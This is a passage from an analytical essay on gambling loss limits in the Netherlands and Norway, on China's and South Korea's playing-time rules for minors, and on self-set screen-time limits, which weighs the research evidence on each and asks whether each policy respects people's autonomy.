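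3. Do the player's income and necessary expenses leave enough for a higher limit? The check may also take some account of savings.

A joint limit would end what Groothuizen calls "hopping between different legal providers", but players could still use illegal sites. The state secretary acknowledges that the risk of players moving to these sites grows with the number who have to take the check. A low joint limit would therefore protect more of the people who stay with licensed firms, but it would also give more people a reason to leave them.

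### Norway's ceiling

Norway has less trouble with second accounts because Norsk Tipping has a monopoly, and a player who reaches its loss limit can't move to another licensed casino. Since 2016, the limit that each customer must choose has covered all of the company's games, with a maximum of NOK 20,000 a month (somewhat under €2,000 at recent exchange rates). The limit applies to net losses, so winnings offset stakes (NewsinEnglish.no, 2016).

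Few players come close to the ceiling. Players set themselves an average limit of NOK 3,600, according to Lottery Daily's *Norsk Tipping lowers loss limits for young players* (2025), and Norsk Tipping describes the maximum as a safety net for those who can't manage their gambling. The company has tighter limits for riskier games, and it cut the monthly maximum for its high-risk online games from NOK 10,000 to 7,500 and then to 5,000, according to Focus Gaming News' *Norsk Tipping cuts monthly loss limits again*.

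Norsk Tipping sets lower limits on total losses for young adults. Since 2023, customers under 20 have been able to lose at most NOK 2,000 a month. In February 2025, the limit became NOK 3,000 for those aged 20 and 21 and NOK 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24 (Norsk Tipping, 2025). When the company set the NOK 2,000 limit, it had about 30,000 customers under 20. Only about 2,000 of them had lost more than that in any month of the previous year, so about 93% could gamble as before, according to figures in Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers*.

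Supporters of strict limits often cite a University of Bergen survey which found that gambling problems in Norway had halved since 2019. The NOK 20,000 ceiling can't explain the drop alone, because it was already about three years old in 2019 and hadn't changed. The tighter limits on risky games are a more likely cause. But over the same period Norway also increased its blocking of payments to foreign sites, restricted advertising and made gambling less available, as the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health notes in *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*. Norsk Tipping also introduced its 15-minute break. Any of these measures might have helped, and a national survey can't separate their effects.

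### Is it fair to stop people who never asked?

| Question | Contact before a high limit | Income check | Norway's flat ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The state's, though some players share it | The state's, though some players share it | The state's, though some players share it |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | By choosing a lower limit, or with a short exchange | Only by giving up further deposits or going to another operator | Not at all within Norsk Tipping |
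| Is it open about itself? | Yes | Yes about the threshold, less so about how each operator judges income | Yes |
| Whom does it catch? | Anyone who wants a high limit, whatever they go on to spend | Anyone who deposits a lot, including people who can afford it | A small number of very heavy losers, including people who can afford it |
| Are they competent adults? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The compulsory contact is the easiest of these to defend because it takes a determined player only a few minutes. It may work mostly by being a nuisance, like the email to customer service in the British experiment.

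The income check is coercive for players who fail it, because it prevents competent adults from spending their own money on something legal. The best defence is that it targets losses people can't afford, which few of them would endorse on reflection. That defence would be stronger if the threshold followed income more closely. A wealthy player has to hand over documents to deposit €800, while someone on a low wage can lose €700 at each of several sites without handing over any. The Dutch state secretary acknowledged to parliament that the planned law will restrict players' freedom to make all their own choices.

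The checks also reduce players' privacy, even for those who pass. Payslips and bank statements can show where someone works, what they owe and what they buy. Under the current system, this information goes to a company that profits if it approves the higher limit, and a player with three accounts may have to send it three times. The government wants an independent body to carry out the new check and intrude as little as possible. That body could tell operators only whether a player passed, without sharing the documents. A central register would still give the state a list of people who gamble online, so it needs strict limits on who can consult it.

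A flat ceiling avoids that intrusion by ignoring people's circumstances. A Norwegian who could comfortably lose NOK 30,000 a month has no way to prove it and no other licensed casino to use. This is coercive paternalism in the sense defined earlier, even though it affects few people. It is tolerable because the ceiling is high, and almost anyone who loses NOK 20,000 every month is in danger of serious debt. The NOK 5,000 limit on riskier games needs better evidence to justify it, since many people could afford to lose that much.

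The lower limits for young adults use age as a rough substitute for income, so no documents are required. The average Dutch adult earns more than twice as much as the average person aged 18 to 23, so a lower threshold is reasonable. It will still be too low for some, such as a 22-year-old electrician with a good wage. The Dutch system lets these people show their income, which is fairer to them than Norway's fixed amounts.

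As in Britain, these limits matter for minors only when they use an adult's account. The Dutch government considered raising the age limit for the riskiest games from 18 to 21, which 85% of the public supported. It has shelved the idea for now because young gamblers might move to illegal sites, where they would have no deposit limit. In a survey, 15% of online gamblers under 21 said they would look for ways to keep gambling if the age limit rose, and another 19% didn't know what they would do.

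## Playing-time bans for minors in China and South Korea

Norway's loss ceiling is hard to defend partly because it stops competent adults from gambling as much as they choose. China and South Korea have imposed equally rigid limits on online gaming, but only for minors, so the case for these bans depends mainly on whether they help children.

### China's rules and the identity checks behind them

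From 1 November 2019, China allowed under-18s to play online games for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since 1 September 2021, they may play only from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. The government said it wanted to prevent addiction and protect children's physical and mental health. Some parents were pleased. One, a teacher in Wuhan, told China Daily that online games were a waste of time (*New curbs safeguard minors playing online games*, 2021).

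*Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, by the economist Zhejian Wang, describes how enforcement works. Players register under their real names, and the company checks their identity against a national database. The game logs minors out when their hour ends and keeps them out until the next permitted hour. Companies that don't comply risk fines or licence suspension. The rules don't cover offline games.

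A minor can get around these restrictions by using an adult's identity, setting a phone's app store to another region, or using a VPN, which hides the user's location. The World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021) quotes a social media user who expected children to "just use their parents' logins". The games company Tencent uses facial recognition to catch children who do this, but a working version of Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* cites reports that about a third of minors have used a parent's account.

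Evasion also makes the industry's figures hard to trust, because a minor playing on a parent's account may be counted as an adult. According to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022), minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on Tencent's games in China in September 2020 and only 0.7% two years later. Other industry figures in Wang's working paper show a much smaller change. The share of minors who played for less than three hours a week (the new weekly total), or not at all, rose from 68% to 75% after the 2021 rule, so about a quarter still reached or exceeded the total.

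### Seven billion hours of play, but no ages

The largest independent study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), analysed 7.04 billion hours of play in China from the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 rule. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. They contained about 2.4 billion player profiles, far more than China's population, so many players must have had several profiles.

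The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. During peer review, they repeated the analysis for the 2021 rule.

| Rule | Heavy play before | Heavy play after | Average weekly play before | Average weekly play after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.77% of profiles | 0.88% | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 | 0.44% of profiles | 0.59% | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

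After China's 2019 rule, the odds that a profile played heavily in a given week were 1.14 times as high as before. Zendle and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat a change as meaningful only if the odds at least doubled, so they don't conclude that the rule backfired. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland and Sweden, which had no such rule.

The researchers looked for several other explanations. There were more public holidays before the rule than after it, so holidays can't explain why heavy play didn't decrease. Average weekly installations dropped from 127 million to 119 million, which gives no sign that children were opening new accounts. The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, including any that seemed to move abroad after the rule, as a VPN user's would. These players became less likely to play heavily as the weeks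 passed, probably because people tire of a game. Once the analysis allowed for that, their odds of heavy play were 1.25 times higher under the rule.

The study's main weakness is that Unity's data don't include ages, so it can't separate minors from adults, whom the rule didn't cover. Suppose minors made up 6.4% of heavy players, the same as their share of playing time at Tencent, and all of them stopped playing heavily on 1 November 2019. The overall share of heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, an odds ratio of about 0.94. Ordinary variation would hide a change that small, since the odds of heavy play in single weeks after the rule ranged from 0.61 to 1.68 times those in single weeks before it.

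The definition of heavy play makes this worse. A teenager who cut down from three hours a day to the legal 90 minutes would not affect the result, because three hours a day did not count as heavy play.

Unity's records also cover only part of the industry. They come mostly from mobile games, many of them made by small companies that may find age checks harder to run than Tencent does. If minors left Tencent's games for smaller ones that didn't check, play in this dataset could have risen while minors' total play fell. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge these limits but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. Their evidence shows that the rule produced no large fall in heavy gaming across these games, but it provides very little information about children.

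### Less time online, but no clear gain in study

A study that knows people's ages gives a different picture. Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, published in the Journal of Development Economics, used a nationally representative household survey to examine the 2021 rule. The main analysis covers high-school students aged 16 to 19 and compares those under 18, who were subject to the rule, with those of 18 and 19, who weren't. It estimates the effect as

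(change among minors from 2020 to 2022) − (change among adults from 2020 to 2022).

The older students show roughly what would have happened to the younger ones without the rule. This method, called difference in differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Wang's working paper gives these estimates for high-school students:

| Outcome | Level before the rule | Estimated effect on minors |
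|---|---|---|
| Daily internet use | 259 minutes | 56 minutes less (about 21%) |
| Share who played online games at all | 58% | 10 to 11 percentage points lower |
| Share who played daily | 24% | 8 to 9 percentage points lower |

The evidence that daily play fell is fairly weak. When Wang included 16- to 19-year-olds outside high school, the falls in gaming were small and statistically insignificant. Internet use fell in both samples.

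Wang found no clear evidence that the students studied more, and no detectable improvement in their marks. Their physical health did not clearly improve either, and there were some signs of worse mental well-being, though the published paper describes the evidence on health as limited.

Wang also examined the scores of 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou on a practice college entrance exam in January 2022. Students who had turned 18 that autumn had been free of the rule for different lengths of time, so Wang could test whether scores fell with more days free of the rule. Wang found no robust effect. In academic schools in areas with good internet coverage, scores fell somewhat after students turned 18, so the rule may have helped a few students there.

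It isn't clear how students spent the missing 56 minutes. Wang's survey data show no significant rise in exercise, reading or watching short videos, although The China Project had reported a shift to short videos. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang finds that revenue from games rated suitable for ages nine and over fell by about 12% relative to other apps, while revenue from book apps rose by about 23%. But these are estimates of spending on iPhones and iPads by people of all ages, so they are a poor measure of how teenagers spent their time. Students may have spread the time over several activities, adding too little to each for a survey of fewer than a thousand students per round to detect.

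Some of the estimated fall in internet use seems likely to reflect under-reporting. The survey relies on what students report, and a 17-year-old who plays illegally on his father's account has a reason not to mention it. By Wang's figures, a typical high-school student played for about 74 minutes a day before the 2021 rule, and the new maximum averages 26, so full compliance would cut play by about 48 minutes a day. The estimated fall in internet use is at least that large, which is surprising if a third of minors were borrowing accounts. However, the estimate is imprecise, and students may have cut other internet use too.

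Both survey rounds took place during the pandemic, which may have affected younger and older students differently. The rule may also have had some effect on the comparison group. In boarding schools, 18-year-olds played less often than 19-year-olds after the rule, perhaps because their younger friends had stopped. An effect on the comparison group would make the estimate too small, while under-reporting would make it too large.

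Internet use fell by about 89 minutes a day among students in households of up to four people, but did not fall significantly among those in larger households. Parents with fewer children may supervise them more closely, or larger families may have more adult accounts for children to borrow.

Zendle and colleagues' results are compatible with Wang's, because 16- and 17-year-olds could have cut their gaming as much as Wang estimates without visibly changing the figures for all Chinese players. Wang's finding would be doubtful if playing records with reliable ages showed no fall in minors' gaming. Game companies keep such records but had not shared them with independent researchers when Zendle and colleagues wrote. The 2021 rule probably reduced older teenagers' gaming, but nobody has shown that it did them much good.

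Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed young people over time and found some reduction in problematic internet use and related distress under the Chinese restrictions. They caution that growing up and school holidays may also have changed internet use, and suggest that meaningful activities and stable routines may do more good than limits on gaming. Cosmos reports in *Mandating out of schools work limits gaming has health benefits in kids* that about 7,000 students in the province of Guangxi spent 46 fewer minutes a day sitting still. But China restricted schoolwork outside school hours at about the same time, so the gaming rule may not be the cause.

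### South Korea's night-time shutdown

South Korea tried a narrower ban. From November 2011, its "shutdown law" barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m., mainly to protect children's sleep and prevent addiction.

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or younger with about 102,000 older ones. Relative to the older group, the younger group's daily internet use was 3.6 minutes lower in 2012 and 3.2 minutes lower in 2013. By 2014 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The law had no detectable effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

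An average reduction of 3.6 minutes may reflect a larger effect on a few people. The average would fall by that amount if 3% of adolescents each gave up two hours of gaming after midnight, and any gain in their sleep would be just as hard to see in the average. But the effect faded within about two years, so the law was not a lasting success even on this generous reading.

*Protecting consumers from themselves* used records of individual players' gaming and spending, which avoids the problems of self-reports. It found that the law reduced overall play, by amounts that varied between players. This is compatible with the survey results, since a player can spend less time on games and more on the rest of the internet.

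As in China, children in South Korea could get around the curfew by borrowing a parent's identity or using an overseas account. The law worked better on players who couldn't hide their identity. A column in The Asia Business Daily, *Shutdown Policy, Let There Be No Second Mistake*, describes a teenage professional who had to leave a StarCraft II match at 11:58 p.m. in 2012 because of the curfew.

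South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2014 by seven votes to two, as Global Voices reported in *South Korea's Late Night Gaming Ban for Kids Ruled Constitutional* (2014). The court explained its thinking about minors in a November 2025 decision on the identity checks required of online games. Open Net Korea's *Minors’ Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026) quotes both sides of the case at length, although the organisation strongly opposes the ruling.

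The majority reasoned that minors often have less self-control than adults and are more vulnerable to gaming addiction. Companies need to know players' ages to apply age limits, and the majority considered a single check at registration only a small burden. The dissent answered that heavy gaming has not been clearly shown to cause the harms attributed to it, so preventing it is not a legitimate state aim, even for minors. It also objected that identity checks expose everyone to possible surveillance and data leaks. If the state must check, the dissent argued, it could ask only for a name and age, or limit checks to games with a demonstrated need for them.

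The majority is right that age limits require age checks, as would an age ban on chatbots. But the checks are justified only if the limits do enough good, and the evaluations of the shutdown law give little reason to think they do. The dissent goes too far in the other direction, because a government can reasonably act to protect children before scientists have settled every question of cause, provided that it looks at the results and is willing to stop if the policy isn't working.

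In August 2021, the South Korean government announced that it would abolish the curfew. According to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children*, its reasons were that the law had no positive effect, that it no longer suited the way people played, and that ministers wanted to give families more control instead of using forcible measures. Parliament passed the repeal that November, and it took effect on 1 January 2022, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*.

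South Korea now relies on a "game time selection system", under which parents or children can ask a company to block the hours they choose. A family could block school nights but leave Saturdays open, which neither the shutdown law nor China's rule allows. The system probably has the same weakness as gamblers' deposit limits, which is that it doesn't help people who never request it. A child whose parents work nights and rarely monitor gaming may need the limit most and be the least likely to get it.

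### A bonus for taking a rest

A game can also make long sessions less rewarding without blocking anyone. Players of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, earn experience points to raise their character's level. In an early test version, they earned points more slowly the longer they played. The game's lead designer, Rob Pardo, said at a 2010 conference that this was meant to discourage sessions of more than a few hours (Engadget, *Rob Pardo speaks about Blizzard game design*, 2010).

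The testers hated falling gradually from 100% of the normal points to 50%, which felt like a punishment. So Pardo doubled the number of points needed to reach the top level, started players at 200% and let them fall to 100%.

Only the labels had changed. Suppose a level originally took 1,000 points, and each monster gave 10 points to a rested player and 5 to a tired one. The rested player needed to kill 100 monsters and the tired one 200. In the new version, the level takes 2,000 points and each monster gives 20 or 10, so both players need the same number of kills as before. Players still applauded the change. Engadget's *WoW Archivist* (2014) lists 200% as the top rate in the original version, so Pardo may have simplified the story, but it also describes the early system as penalising long play.

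This is good evidence that people dislike a limit less when it looks like a reward, but not that they play less, because Pardo gave no figures on playing time. In a 2006 talk, he described the system as a help to casual players with four or five hours a week to spare (Koster's notes, *AGC*). The most committed players stayed unrested all the time, and some may have played longer because they needed twice as many kills to reach each level. The bonus could also tempt people to log in after a day off to avoid wasting it.

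### How the bans and the bonus answer the autonomy questions

| Question | China's 2021 rule | South Korea's shutdown law | South Korea's selection system | World of Warcraft's rest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The state's view of what is good for children | The state's view of what is good for children | The parents' or the child's own | The developer's, though some players share it |
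| How easily can a person refuse it? | Not lawfully, but often by borrowing an adult's account | Not lawfully, but often by borrowing an adult's account | By not asking for it, though a child may have little say if a parent asks | By playing on at the slower rate |
| Is it open about itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Players can see the rates, but not necessarily the reason for them |
| Whom does it catch? | Every under-18 who plays online, and adults who must prove their age | Under-16s who wanted to play after midnight, and adults who had to prove their age | Children whose families ask | Everyone who plays for a long time |
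| Are they competent adults? | No, though some nearly are | No | No | Some are |

A night-time ban for under-16s is fairly easy to defend in principle. Most parents would want a 12-year-old in bed by midnight, and the ban left the rest of the day free. The ban failed mainly because it didn't noticeably improve sleep, and so small a benefit didn't justify checking everyone's identity.

China's rule is harder to justify because it restricts far more. It affects an estimated 107 million young people, most of whom have no gaming problem, and it treats a nine-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. Many of the most popular games are also social, so a teenager who can't play on a Tuesday may lose an evening with friends. The rule might still be justified if it prevented serious dependence or clearly improved children's lives, but Wang's results show little sign of such benefits for older teenagers. The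 results don't cover anyone under 16, for whom the rule might be easier to justify.

The rule also overrides parents who would allow more playing time. Some of them probably lend their children their accounts, which restores a kind of parental consent but teaches children to deal with a bad rule by lying about who they are. A better law would let parents lift the limit openly. It could still set a strict default for young children, to give those with inattentive parents some protection.

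The sharp cut-off at 18 is another mistake. A student may play for only three hours a week until her 18th birthday, then for as long as she likes, without having practised setting her own limits. The slight fall in some Binzhou students' scores after they turned 18 may reflect this, though the result is not robust enough to prove it. Norway raises its gambling limits in steps between the ages of 18 and 25. A gaming limit could loosen in the same way from about 13, letting teenagers decide more for themselves each year.

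## Screen-time limits that social media users set themselves

Many adults would like to stop using social media sooner than they do. They can set a daily time limit on their phone, much as a gambler can set a deposit limit. How much this helps depends on why people use it more than they planned, and on what the phone does when the time runs out.

### Present bias

Suppose a woman would gain 10 units of enjoyment from an extra hour of scrolling tonight but lose 12 tomorrow because she'll be tired at work. If she weighed both days equally, she would go to bed. But suppose she gives anything that happens tomorrow only 0.7 of the weight it would have today. The loss then counts as 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, which is less than 10, so she scrolls. A day earlier, she would have discounted both the enjoyment and the tiredness, because both lay in the future. She would have compared 10 × 0.7 = 7 with 8.4 and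 chosen to stop.

Economists call this present bias. The day before, a lock on the app is worth 8.4 − 7 = 1.4 to her. People who expect to change their minds like this should be willing to pay to remove the temptation, as John explains in *When Commitment Fails*.

She has to know herself fairly well, though. In this example, she will scroll if tomorrow counts for less than 10/12 (about 0.83). If she believes her figure is 0.85, she expects to stop unaided and sees no use for a lock. The economist David Laibson (2018) says in a lecture that people who are unaware of their bias "prefer freedom" and would never bind themselves without some other benefit.

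An experiment described in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) found that present bias can't be the only reason people depart from their plans. The results are also consistent with people underestimating how busy they will be. Someone who always expects next week to be quieter may need a record of past weeks more than a lock on their apps.

### Two offers to 1,933 people

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most informative experiment on self-set limits. The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones, who installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day. It ran in three-week periods from spring to late July 2020, and the analysis covers 1,933 people.

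The researchers randomly assigned two offers independently of each other, so some participants received both. They paid a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and told them about the payment three weeks in advance. They gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits.

1. The user chooses a number of minutes for any app. The limit, or any later change to it, takes effect the next day.
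2. The phone warns the user five minutes and one minute before the time runs out.
3. At the limit, the app closes. Depending on the version, the user can extend the time at once, extend it after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not extend it at all that day.

The researchers randomly assigned equal numbers of users to each of the five versions, so about four in five users couldn't override a limit immediately. Because changes don't take effect until the next day, people set their limits when they are comparing 7 with 8.4.

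| | Payment | Limit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the six apps while the offer lasted | 56 minutes a day less (39%) | 22 minutes a day less (16%) |
| Persistence | 19 minutes less in the three weeks after payment ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that | Still 19 minutes less in the last of the 12 weeks |
| Use of other apps on the phone | No detectable change | 12 minutes a day more |
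| How much less people wished they used their phone | Gap narrowed by about 9 percentage points | Gap narrowed by about 5 percentage points |
| Overall wellbeing | 0.09 standard deviations higher | 0.04 higher, not statistically significant |

About 89% of the people offered the tool set a binding limit at some point, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks, whereas only about 4% of bet365 customers set a deposit limit when invited. The 22-minute reduction is an average over everyone offered the tool, including people who ignored it. But more than half of that time moved to other apps, so total phone use fell by only about 10 minutes. People with the tool also reported using the six apps slightly more on other devices.

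Why the limits caused more displacement than the payment did is unclear, and Allcott and colleagues leave the question open.

The payment led people to use social media less for three weeks and also afterwards, which suggests that use is partly a habit. A smaller trial with a 30-minute daily cap, *Causal effects of social media use*, is harder to interpret. Average use in the capped group fell from 84 minutes to 20 and then returned to 80. In the uncapped group, use rose from 80 minutes to 103 over the same period, so the cap either had no lasting effect or prevented a rise.

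The effects on wellbeing were small and came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither offer significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Even the payment's effect on overall wellbeing was no longer significant at the 5% level after correcting for testing several outcomes. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. However, participants knew which offer they had received, and people who have just tried to cut down may describe themselves more favourably.

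### From 24 minutes to 31%

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They derived this figure from a model of how people choose and didn't observe a fall in use of that size.

The model has three main parts. The first is habit. Past use builds up a stock that makes people want to use the apps more, and a fraction ρ of it survives from one three-week period to the next:

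next stock = ρ × (current stock + current use).

The second is temptation, the extra value an hour of scrolling seems to have at the moment of choice but not when people plan ahead. It has much the same effect as the discount of 0.7 in the example. The third is partial awareness of both. Participants predicted the payment's lasting effect quite accurately, but they barely cut their use in advance to make the paid weeks easier. They also underestimated temptation, by about a quarter according to the model.

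The estimate of 31% takes four steps.

1. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours. Dividing one by the other shows that each further hour of reduction takes about $2.68.
2. In its first three weeks, the limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. A charge of 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so the researchers put temptation at $1.09 an hour. This assumes that the tool removes all temptation.
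3. After the payment ended, its effect shrank from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then 12.3. This pattern gives a ρ of about 0.30. It also implies that a permanent extra minute a day creates enough habit to add another 0.49 minutes, which in turn add 0.24, and so on.
4. Removing temptation permanently would therefore reduce use by

24.3 × 1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of 153.

About half of the 48 minutes comes from the experiment and the rest from the habit calculation. Without habit, the estimate would be 16%. The model also predicts that the effect of limits will grow as old habits fade, but in the experiment it shrank slightly, from 24 minutes to 19. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. Either is possible, but the 48-minute figure is a prediction that their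 data don't yet support.

The second step could underestimate or overestimate the effect of temptation. If people still gave in to temptation by extending their limits, the true effect is larger, and most of the 19 alternative estimates in the paper are higher for reasons of this kind. But a limit can also stop use that the person would have endorsed. Someone halfway through a recipe in a web browser may give up instead of waiting 20 minutes, just as people in the British gambling experiment kept a £50 limit because changing it was a nuisance. The model would wrongly treat the time not spent on the recipe as use caused by temptation.

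The evidence on awareness also has a weakness. Coutts and Toussaert (2025) point out that researchers who ask for a single prediction ignore how uncertain people are. Participants earned a reward if their prediction came within 15 minutes of their actual use, which encouraged them to give the most likely figure. Someone who expects to spend two hours a day, with a small chance of falling ill and spending four, could sensibly answer "two hours" without being naive about their own behavior. Across many people, such predictions would fall below actual use on average, and the shortfall in the experiment was only about 6 minutes a day. This doesn't affect the 31% estimate, because the main version of the model doesn't use the shortfall.

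Individuals also differ widely from the average. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% is a share of time, not the share of users who are addicted. The researchers define addiction as habit combined with self-control problems, so use can count as addictive even if it doesn't crowd out anything a person values. They put the average loss from overuse at only $4.62 per person over three weeks. Some of the 13% may well be dependent, but the experiment can't show how many.

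### Does using a free tool show a wish to be bound?

The uptake of 89% may not show that people want to be held to their plans. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues argue that people may accept such a tool to please the researchers, or choose it more or less at random because it is unfamiliar.

Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for 12 weeks, whereas Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision. People who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is good evidence that the choices weren't random, but weaker evidence that people weren't just trying to please the researchers, because the surveys led them through setting limits and encouraged them to match the limits to the amount of use they had called ideal.

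This guidance seems to have mattered. Before the experiment, 34% of participants said they were "not at all" interested in limiting their use of apps. Only 11% of those offered the tool never set a binding limit, so at least 23% set one despite having had no interest. A limit counted as binding even if it would have reduced a person's use of only one app on a single day of the three-week baseline period.

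The money people would give up to keep the tool is better evidence of demand. On average, they would have forgone $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, and 58% would have forgone something, though some of them may have valued the warnings more than the lock. Comparing the five versions of the tool could settle this. If people who could extend a limit immediately cut their use as much as people who couldn't extend it at all, the reminder would account for most of the reduction. Allcott and colleagues are studying this comparison with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, but the brief doesn't include the results.

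The sample was unusual as well. The researchers showed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to about 3.3 million people, and 26,101 clicked. The advertisements didn't mention phone use, which should have reduced the number of people who joined to get help. But participants had to let an app track their phones for months. Two-thirds of them had a college degree, compared with 30% of American adults, and their average age was 34. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when most participants said they were using their phones more than usual, and before short videos became as common as they are now. The estimated effect of self-control problems grew when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the adult population. Differences they didn't record, such as patience with surveys, may remain.

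### Limits that a tap dismisses

The limits built into most phones are much weaker than those in the experiment. According to Android Police's *Digital Wellbeing is so frustrating* (2021), when time runs out on an iPad, the user can extend it by one minute, by 15 minutes or for the rest of the day. The woman in the example can therefore decide whether to keep going just when scrolling is worth 10 and tomorrow's tiredness feels like 8.4.

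People often override reminders of the limits they set themselves. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, tested Wellspent, an app that covers the screen with a reminder once a session passes a length the user has chosen. The user can dismiss the reminder and carry on. The researchers randomly gave 35 of 70 iPhone users the app, and in their first week with it those users carried on after about two-thirds of 19,522 reminders.

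Even so, daily use of participants' most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes relative to the control group. One reason may be that the reminders were so frequent, at about 80 per person per day, though some users complained that a fault made them reappear. If people stop after one reminder in three, frequent reminders can still shorten many sessions. But only 45 people supplied complete screen-time data, and those with the app had started with heavier use, which might have fallen anyway. The trial found no significant reduction in problematic social media use, its main outcome, and the researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the app.

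A single reminder at a generous limit may have no effect on use, or even increase it. In *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin. In most of them, more than 3,000 adults divided five or six minutes between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and dull paid work. People who set a limit they could dismiss on the enjoyable activity usually spent as long on it as people without one, or longer. In one experiment, only 8% of participants realised that the limit was increasing their time, and 51% thought it was reducing it.

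The proposed explanation is that people treat a limit as a budget, so someone who sets a limit of an hour may feel free to use all of it. Very low limits did reduce use, including when researchers randomly assigned participants to choose from low limits. In a separate study, nearly 300 adults set limits with TikTok's own tool. The most popular choice was 60 minutes a day, although most people who chose it had been using the app for much less. Only those who chose 40 minutes, the lowest option, cut their use, and they may have been the most determined. Laboratory sessions lasting minutes are weak evidence about months of use at home, but the budget explanation is consistent with the different result in *Digital Addiction*, where participants based their limits on how much they ideally wanted to use each app.

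Apple's ordinary limits may still help people who want to cut down. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) cites work by Ruru Hoong which found that the limits can reduce time spent in the chosen apps. The wider evidence is weak. The review *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Apps Designed to Reduce Mobile Phone Use* rated only one of 19 studies as methodologically strong.

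*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which stricter enforcement of limits reduced screen time more but also frustrated people, some of whom gave up the tool altogether. Users of one program, HabitLab, tended to start with demanding restrictions and switch to easier ones over time. In a survey described in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), people who had abandoned limit apps called them annoying and impractical.

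One problem with time limits is that they restrict good and bad use equally. A 30-minute limit on YouTube counts time spent on a programming lesson the same as time spent on prank videos. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half of the changes users wanted concerned what they watched, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies. About a third concerned watching less.

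A delay is a possible compromise between a lock and a prompt. If a user who reaches her limit at 11 p.m. can resume only at 11.20, the pleasure is no longer immediate, so it outweighs tomorrow's tiredness less easily. If she needs the app for a good reason, she can still use it after the wait. Allcott and colleagues favour this approach in their brief, but they say the right amount of friction is an open question.

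### What the researchers now recommend

In the brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require phone makers and platforms to build in better limits and regularly prompt users to consider setting one. They argue that people rarely use the existing tools partly because companies bury them in menus. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) documents this problem on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Instagram puts its controls under "Time Management", YouTube uses labels such as "Time Watched", and TikTok uses other terms, so someone who has found the setting on one platform may have to search for it again on another.

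The experiment provides fairly good evidence for prompts that help people choose a limit below their current use. According to the brief, merely offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect. The brief also proposes default limits that users can adjust or turn off. The evidence for these is weaker because the experiment didn't test them; every participant with a limit had chosen it.

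### How self-set limits answer the autonomy questions

| Question | Limit that binds for minutes or until the next day | Limit that a tap dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's own, though a prompt may have suggested it | The user's own |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | By not setting one; after that, only by waiting | At any time, with one tap |
| Is it open about itself? | Yes, if it explains the delay beforehand | Yes, though many people can't find the setting |
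| Whom does it catch? | Only people who set one | Only people who set one |
| Are they competent adults? | Yes, in the experiment | Usually |

Neither kind of limit is coercive when an adult has chosen it. A binding limit does more to help users keep to their own plans, for the same reason that a casino should keep to a gambler's earlier request. With binding limits, participants who had shown more interest in restricting their use, or more signs of addiction, reported two to three times as much improvement in their phone use and wellbeing as the rest.

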